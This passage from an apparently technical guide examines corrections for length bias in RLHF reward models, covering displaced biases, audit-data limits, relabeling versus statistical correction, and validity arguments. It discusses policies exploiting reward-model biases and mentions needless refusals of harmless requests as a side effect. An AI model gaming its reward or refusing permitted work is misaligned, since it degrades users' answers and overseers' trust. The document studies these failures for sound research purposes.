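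Other features may shift in other settings. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Miao and colleagues used the same kind of penalty with PPO and found that the remaining problem was needless refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty. In the Llama experiment, sycophancy did not change consistently.

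### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original score with one trained on the corrected score. They consider whether the second policy's responses are better or worse, and whether any irrelevant feature other than the one the correction targets has changed.

| Quality of responses | Other irrelevant features unchanged | Another irrelevant feature changed |
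|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| The same | No effect | Displaced bias |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful displaced bias |

The researchers call a displaced bias "reward bias substitution" and place the Llama experiment in the bottom right cell. They call a correction sensitive to its audit data if estimating it on a different set of responses would move it to another cell.

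This scheme can mislead in two ways. First, it leaves out the target, so a correction that halves the length of answers without changing their quality would count as having no effect, unless the construct statement treats needless length as a loss of quality. Second, it counts any change in another irrelevant feature as a displaced bias, even a fall in something the developer would like to reduce. Developers therefore need to report the size and direction of each change as well as its category.

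### Why audit data cannot distinguish these outcomes

The same correction can produce different outcomes from different starting models, even when its results on the audit data are identical. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with an example that has two irrelevant features, and the version here changes some of the numbers. Suppose that a response has length $L$, expressed confidence $C$ and true quality $Q$, each measured in standard deviations. The reward model adds all three, and the correction removes length:

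$$s = L + C + Q, \qquad s' = C + Q.$$

In the audit data, the three are unrelated. The original score correlates .58 with both length and quality. The corrected score does not correlate with length and correlates .71 with quality, so the correction looks like a clear success.

Now suppose that a developer uses these scores to train four different starting models. In the responses of some models, length goes with confidence or quality. With normally distributed features, training under the usual objective shifts the average of a feature $f$ by

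$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,s)}{\beta},$$

where the covariance is among the starting model's own responses. The table gives the shifts for $\beta=1$, first with the original score and then with the corrected one. Confidence and quality are unrelated in all four models.

| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Shift in confidence | Shift in quality | Outcome |
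|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Successful correction |
| B | −.5 | −.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Improvement with a side effect |
| C | −.5 | .25 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.25 → 1.0 | Harmful displaced bias |
| D | 0 | .5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

Model A's long answers tend to have little content, so rewarding length made its answers worse and removing that reward improves them. Model D's long answers are usually its better ones, so removing the reward makes its answers somewhat worse. Models B and C hedge more in long answers, so they expressed less confidence when length was rewarded and express more after the correction.

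The audit data and the two scoring formulas are the same in every case, so any statistic a developer computes from the audit data is also the same, even if the developer knows the true quality of every audited response. Adding more features or harder comparisons to a benchmark doesn't solve this problem if its responses still don't come from the policy.

The proof assumes that the audit data differ from the starting model's responses. A developer who audits the starting model's own responses can see the correlations in the table, and can then estimate the result of training by weighting each response in proportion to $e^{s/\beta}$. This estimate is unreliable when training favors responses that the starting model rarely gives, and problems often occur in these cases. The proof also assumes that training reaches the best possible policy under its objective. Normal distributions and additive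 scores simplify the arithmetic, but the argument needs only one set of cases in which the outcomes differ.

A proof by example doesn't show how often audit data mislead. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' study of ten reward models, in which those with higher accuracy on RewardBench usually gave better results. The rank correlation was .75 when the reward models chose the best of several answers and .61 when PPO trained a policy against them. Audit accuracy is therefore useful for discarding bad scorers, but it is weak evidence that a correction has worked.

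Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measurements on the trained policies are enough to identify the outcome. This is true almost by definition, since changes in those policies define the categories. The proof assumes that true quality is known, but measuring it is the difficult part in practice.

### What published corrections have reported

A published correction can pass one check and fail another. Lamparth and colleagues had five reward models pick the best of 64 answers to each request, with and without a correction, and compared the picks using length-controlled win rates. Huang and colleagues' calibration had nearly eliminated the pooled correlation with length, but it made the picks significantly better for two reward models and significantly worse for two others. All these changes were small, with win rates between 48.2% and 51.2%. On school mathematics, the calibration lowered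 the accuracy of one model's picks from 71.5% to 67.9%. The probes improved the picks for four of the five models and made them worse for the fifth, with a win rate of 46.2%. Three of the researchers who ran this comparison had also helped develop the probes.

They then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that its correction succeeded. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the best-of-64 test. Another twelve reported that trained policies improved, but did not measure enough other features to rule out that the bias had moved to one of them. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a trained policy. None of the 30 measured how much confidence a trained policy's responses expressed.

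This finding is about missing evidence, and many of the corrections may work well. Some of the classifications are open to dispute. Park and colleagues' length penalty is among the five because the win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45% in one setting. The survey estimates that this drop is statistically significant, but Park and colleagues say it is not. The work on Crome came closer than most to providing the required evidence because its developers also measured refusals of harmless requests. These were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common with Crome's reward model than with the ordinary one.

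### A test under optimization

A developer can repeat the e-rater challenge before training anything. People or a language model try to write bad answers that get high corrected scores. This takes few resources, and each bad answer that scores high reveals a feature to track in the full test.

The list of features should also include those in the construct statement. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, because they tend to vary together. The paper analyzes 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage endorsement, though the data can't show that it would.

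Automated searches can suggest features that people might not think of. Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy searched for biases in the same Skywork reward model that the Llama experiment used. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favored ten that a strong AI judge counted against a response. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

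The full test needs at least two starting models from different families. The developer optimizes each model separately against the original and corrected scores, with the same prompts and the same amount of training. Choosing the best of many sampled answers takes the least compute. A short run of reinforcement learning is closer to actual use, because the policy can move towards answers that the starting model rarely gives. Both methods need several seeds. Even with four, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda=8$ ran from 29% to 52%.

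The two scores should also have the same spread. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but affects the best policy in the same way as halving $\beta$. In the example with four starting models, removing length lowers the standard deviation of the score on the audit data from 1.73 to 1.41, so the corrected score also puts less optimization pressure on the policy. Dividing each score by its standard deviation on a fixed set of responses makes the comparison fairer.

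Correctness should be measured by something that was not used in the reward or the correction, such as known answers, code tests or experts who don't see the scores. An AI judge with the same rubric as the reward is unsuitable because it can repeat the reward's mistakes. The measures should include open-ended tasks as well as multiple-choice questions, since in the Llama experiment the loss of accuracy appeared only on the open-ended questions.

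The next table compares the policy trained on the length-corrected score with the one trained on the original score and gives the likely meaning of each pattern.

| Quality | Other tracked features | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Steady | The correction works for these features and starting models | Use it, and keep checking samples |
| Higher | One changes | The correction helps but has a side effect | Check the construct statement to see whether the change matters |
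| The same | Steady | If answers are shorter, the correction saved words at no cost; otherwise it did little | Keep it only if answers are shorter |
| The same or lower | One changes | The policy may be exploiting a different feature | Find out how the score treats that feature before training further |
| Lower | Steady | Overcorrection, or a change in something untracked | Try weaker corrections and read the responses |
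| Depends on the starting model | Any | The correction suits some models only | Repeat the test for each new starting model |

When quality falls, trying weaker corrections helps to identify the cause. Suppose the developer subtracts only a fraction $c$ of the length effect. If quality at some intermediate value of $c$ is higher than with no correction, the full correction was too strong. For model D in the earlier example, the shift in quality is $1.5 - 0.5c$, so a correction of any strength lowers quality. In that case, the reward for length was helping to select better answers.

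Some apparent changes will be due to chance. If a developer tracks ten unrelated features and tests each at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to change even if none has. Repeating the test with new seeds and prompts will usually show which changes are real. It also helps to estimate the correction twice, once from human preferences and once from an AI judge's. If the two versions lead to different outcomes, the developer has to decide which preferences are closer to the construct before using either.

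Correcting several features at once leaves fewer features for a bias to shift to, but the corrected score still needs the same test. A good result covers only the features the developer measured, so during training people should read a random sample of the highest-scoring responses, where an unmeasured feature is most likely to become noticeable.

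## Choosing between a statistical correction and a change in judging

A developer whose reward model favors long answers can statistically adjust the scores or the training data, or have people judge the answers again under better instructions. Either approach can make long and short answers win equally often, but the two can leave very different numbers of correct labels.

### One data set, two remedies

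An invented data set of 1,000 pairs shows the difference. Each pair has a longer and a shorter response, and careful judgment would find the longer one better in 500 pairs. The developer has only quick labels, which mark the longer response as better in 440 of those 500 pairs and in 200 of the other 500. The labels therefore favor the longer response in 640 pairs, and 740 of the 1,000 labels are correct.

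The simplest statistical correction is to force parity by flipping 140 of the 640 "longer wins" labels. Since 440 of the 640 are right, 140 picked at random will include about 96 right labels and 44 wrong ones. Flipping them leaves about 688 right labels in the whole dataset. If the developer rereads carefully and flips only wrong labels, 880 are right.

| Labels | Longer wins | Right | Wrongly favor longer | Wrongly favor shorter |
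|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick labels | 640 | 740 | 200 | 60 |
| 140 flipped at random | 500 | 688 | 156 | 156 |
| 140 wrong labels flipped | 500 | 880 | 60 | 60 |

The last two sets would score the same on a check that counted only how often the longer response won. A set with only 600 correct labels would also pass, the number that would remain if all 140 flipped labels had been correct before they were flipped.

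Random flipping does less harm than the drop from 740 to 688 correct labels suggests, because the remaining errors no longer favor either length. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random label noise, while systematic errors bias a model in one direction and ordinary training doesn't remove them. A reward model trained on the set with 688 correct labels might therefore score short answers more fairly than one trained on the set with 740, although it would need more data to learn as much about quality.

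That advantage depends on length and quality being unrelated. If the longer response is truly better in 600 pairs, the 640 quick labels that favor it overstate its wins by only 40. Parity allows only 500 labels to favor the longer response, so at least 100 labels must be wrong. Whichever labels the developer flips, those that wrongly favor the shorter response will outnumber those that wrongly favor the longer one by exactly 100, which replaces a mild bias towards length with a stronger bias against it.

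Something similar happened to RewardBench, where the shorter response is usually the correct choice. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its designers, who tried to control for length by limiting how long the preferred responses could be. On RM-Bench, where the responses are matched in style, a predictor given only surface form got 54.7% of pairs right, the closest to chance of the paired-response sets they tested.

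### What a hundred careful judgments add

The 640 figure can't tell the developer whether the longer response is better in 500 pairs or 600. It would be the same if every label were right and the longer response were better in 640. To find out, the developer can have people relabel a random sample of 100 pairs under a written rubric, without seeing the quick labels. If the true figure is 500, a typical sample would look like this:

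| Quick label | Rubric favors longer | Rubric favors shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer wins | 44 | 20 | 64 |
| Shorter wins | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In the bottom row, the longer response is ahead in half the pairs, with a sampling error of about nine percentage points either way. That range just excludes 600. In the sample, 20 "longer wins" labels were overturned but only six "shorter wins" labels were, a split that would happen by chance about 1% of the time if errors were equally likely in both directions.

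Reading the 26 overturned pairs can show what went wrong. If raters mistook repetition for extra content, clearer instructions may help. If they missed dangerous advice in long answers, the labels leave out part of the construct, and adjusting for length won't add it.

Such a sample need not cost much. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, careful labels cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair and took between ten seconds and five minutes each. At those rates, 100 pairs would cost $10 to $70 and take at most about eight hours. A million would cost $100,000 to $700,000, and pairs that need a pharmacist or a lawyer would cost more. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the project's initial set hardly improved the reward model. With 290,000 curated pairs, however, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. These results support careful labeling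 in general, but they do not show how much it reduces length bias, because curation changed more than the balance of lengths.

A developer who relabels only part of the data should draw from both the "longer wins" and the "shorter wins" labels. Relabeling only the 640 "longer wins" labels would correct all 200 errors among them and bring the number of right labels to 940, but the 60 labels that wrongly favor the shorter response would remain. The longer response would then win only 440 times when it should win 500.

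If the budget covers only the sample, it can still set the size of a statistical correction. The rubric upheld 69% of the "longer wins" labels and 83% of the "shorter wins" labels. The developer can train the reward model to predict a 69% chance that the longer response is better when the quick label says so, and a 17% chance when it doesn't. Across the whole set, the average is

$$0.64 \times 0.69 + 0.36 \times 0.17 \approx 0.50.$$

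If the longer response were better in 600 pairs, the same procedure would aim for 60%, because its target comes from the careful judgments rather than an assumption of parity. The procedure doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and it treats all labels in a group as equally doubtful.

### Cheaper ways to find wrong labels

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method that needs no new judgments. It gives full weight to every label that matches the ranking of the model being trained, and adjusts only the labels that don't. When the researchers flipped 10–30% of the labels, the policy trained with this method did better in evaluations than one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. They also prove that having only one label per pair limits what any method can recover, because a wrong label can be detected only if one response is clearly better than the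 other.

Shared preferences are harder for this method to handle. A model trained on labels that favor length will learn to favor length too, so its predictions may match many of the wrong labels, and the method would leave those labels unchanged.

Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes a hybrid system in which human scorers handle the responses that the scoring engine is least confident about. The engine performed poorly on those responses, which suggests that its confidence was a useful guide. Confidence may be a poor guide to errors caused by length bias. In the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained, the most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer was right, and a system that sent only uncertain pairs to people would miss them.

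*Metric Match* (2026) notes that bias correction for AI judges usually relies on human labels for a random subset, and proposes using labels from several models to choose the subset. This could make better use of a small budget, but if all the models favor length, their labels may not identify the pairs where that bias matters, so at least part of the sample should be random.

An AI judge could cheaply apply the rubric to all 1,000 pairs, but in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge's labels matched the original human votes only 68% of the time. Some mismatches may be the voters' mistakes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds that AI judges often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, so a rubric with separate criteria doesn't guarantee separate judgments. A developer can test the judge on the 100 pairs people have relabeled before using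 it to relabel the rest.

### A validity argument for a reward model

Better labels are only part of the case for using a score. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, describes argument-based validation, a way to organize the whole case. The developer first writes down the chain of claims that leads from a response to a score and from the score to its use, then checks the evidence for each. Kane distinguishes four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. If any one of them fails, the argument fails, even if the evidence for the others is strong.

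For the assistant that answers questions about over-the-counter medicines, the conclusion might be that training on the reward model's scores will produce answers that help adults without medical training act correctly and safely. The argument for this conclusion has four steps.

| Inference | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The scores follow the construct statement | A relabeled random sample; scores that stay level when an answer is padded and fall when a dose is wrong |
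| Generalization | Other qualified raters and other questions about medicines would give similar results | Agreement between independent raters; accuracy on new prompts for each kind of question |
| Extrapolation | Readers act more safely after reading higher-scoring answers | A study in which readers say what they would do and pharmacists, unaware of the scores, mark their decisions |
| Decision | Training on the scores improves the assistant | Policies trained from at least two starting models, with independent checks of accuracy, safety, confidence and tone |

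Distinguishing between the links helps a developer avoid collecting the wrong evidence. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on applying Kane's approach, places rater selection and training under scoring, and agreement between raters under generalization. In the invented data set, more quick labels would support generalization, because they would show the same preference for length again, but they would not strengthen the scoring claim.

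*A contemporary approach to validity arguments* recommends concentrating on the most questionable assumptions in the chain. In the invented data set, the most questionable assumption is the scoring claim, because applying the rubric reversed nearly a third of the "longer wins" labels. For a reward model with carefully checked labels, it is more likely to be the claim about training. Someone who uses the scores only to compare two finished assistants needs a different final claim and can skip the training runs.

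A developer may also use a reward model that someone else built. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that the provider supply evidence of a system's capabilities and known limits, and that whoever deploys the system justify their particular use of it. A provider's results on general chat would therefore not establish that the model can score advice about medicines.

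The evidence needed also depends on the kind of scorer. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) compare several kinds for exams. When a program predicts human ratings from a language model's internal representations, much as a reward model does, the argument for the scores' validity rests heavily on the quality of those ratings. A prompted language model that has not been trained on human ratings lacks this link. For such a model, Casabianca and colleagues ask for more evidence, including a record of how the developer chose the prompt, studies of whether scores stay consistent over time, and expert review of the model's stated reasoning.

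### When to accept an automated score

Testing agencies also need a rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough. In 2012, three ETS researchers, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out guidelines for using automated scores alongside human ones in high-stakes tests. They call for five kinds of evidence:

- the scoring method suits the purpose of the test
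- automated scores agree with human scores
- automated scores relate as expected to independent measures
- the results hold across tasks and versions of the test
- the consequences are acceptable for test takers as a whole and for subgroups

Many testing programs have adopted numerical cut-offs for the second kind. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) lists a minimum of .70 for agreement between machine and human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa or correlation, at which the machine accounts for about half the variance. This agreement should also be less than .10 below the agreement between two human raters, and the average machine and human scores should differ by less than .15 standard deviations.

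A scorer that relies on length can meet such cut-offs. In the ASAP essays that Jeon and Strube studied, length alone correlated .70 with human scores on average, so a word count would just reach the first cut-off. It would still fail the framework as a whole, because counting words doesn't suit a test of writing ability, but someone who adopts only the cut-offs loses that protection.

The 2023 memo examines a stricter measure of agreement, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE):

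$$\mathrm{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

Here $M$ is the machine's score, and $T$ is the average score a response would get from a very large number of human raters. A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the machine does no better than giving every response the overall average. One test item had a kappa of .86 and almost identical human and machine averages, yet its PRMSE was only .25. Even a PRMSE of 1 would not rule out length bias, because $T$ includes any preference that the raters share.

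For preference labels, it is useful to compare the agreement a perfect judge would reach with the agreement available from surface features alone. Chen and colleagues call a similar gap "validation power", with human agreement as the upper limit. In the invented data set, always picking the longer response matches 64% of the quick labels, while a perfect judge would match only 74%. A reward model that matched 80% would look better than the perfect judge, but it could reach that figure only by reproducing some of the raters' mistakes. The length rule would match 50% of the rubric's labels and a perfect judge would match 100%, so agreement with those labels would be much stronger evidence that a model judges well.

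*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* rejects any universal accuracy threshold and argues that the required evidence should depend on the claim, on how serious and reversible the errors are, and on the alternatives. That seems right for reward models too, since a scorer good enough to sort drafts for human editors may not be good enough to train an assistant that gives medical advice.

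### Matching the remedy to the fault

The relabeled sample helps locate the fault. If relabeling with the rubric reverses many "longer wins" labels, the original labels are biased. If the labels hold up but the better response is usually the longer one, the pairs are unbalanced. A reward model that still scores padded copies higher after training on sound labels and balanced pairs has probably learned a shortcut. The sample won't reveal a fault if the rubric omits something important or if the problem starts only when a policy optimizes the score.

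| Fault | Remedy | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Better instructions and relabeling under a rubric | Moderate; high if it needs experts | The new raters share the old preference |
| Unbalanced pairs | More pairs in which the better response is the shorter one | Moderate: new responses and labels | Brevity becomes the new cue |
| A shortcut in fitting | Pairs with the same content at different lengths, or a length correction in the loss | Low to moderate, plus retraining | The model stops crediting useful detail |
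| A missing part of the construct | New rubric criteria, with fresh judgments on them | High: expert time and new data | Responses mention the right things without getting them right |
| Optimization pressure | Fresh labels on the policy's own responses, tighter limits on training, and repeated tests | High: several training runs | The bias moves to another feature |

Unbalanced pairs should be corrected with new data because the existing labels may all be right. If the longer response is better in 640 of the 1,000 pairs, flipping 140 labels to balance the set would create 140 errors. Adding 280 pairs in which the shorter response is better would also balance it, with 640 wins for each side, and leave every label correct.

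Normalization is the better choice when relabeling is impractical and the construct statement already defines the feature as irrelevant. The operator of a large leaderboard cannot ask its anonymous users to reconsider their votes, but it can remove the advantage a response gains from appearing on the left, as Arena does. A developer can also correct finished scores within minutes, whereas the Skywork labeling took roughly nine months, so a developer can use a statistical correction while relabeling is under way.

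Normalization may also be necessary when changes in judging haven't removed the bias. If trained raters still score padded copies of responses higher than the originals, the developer can measure the average difference and subtract it. Removing the whole correlation between score and length would overcorrect.

A statistical correction is a poor choice when nobody knows how length relates to quality, and especially poor when the score misses something important. For example, if a score for medical answers doesn't account for drug interactions, removing its reward for length will produce shorter answers that may be just as dangerous.

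The evidence will often narrow the possibilities without settling which one is true. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same action would be justified under each credible possibility. If the longer response is better in between 500 and 600 of the 1,000 pairs, a correction that lowers its expected share of wins from 64% to 60% is justified throughout that range. Lowering it to 50% would first require more careful judgments.
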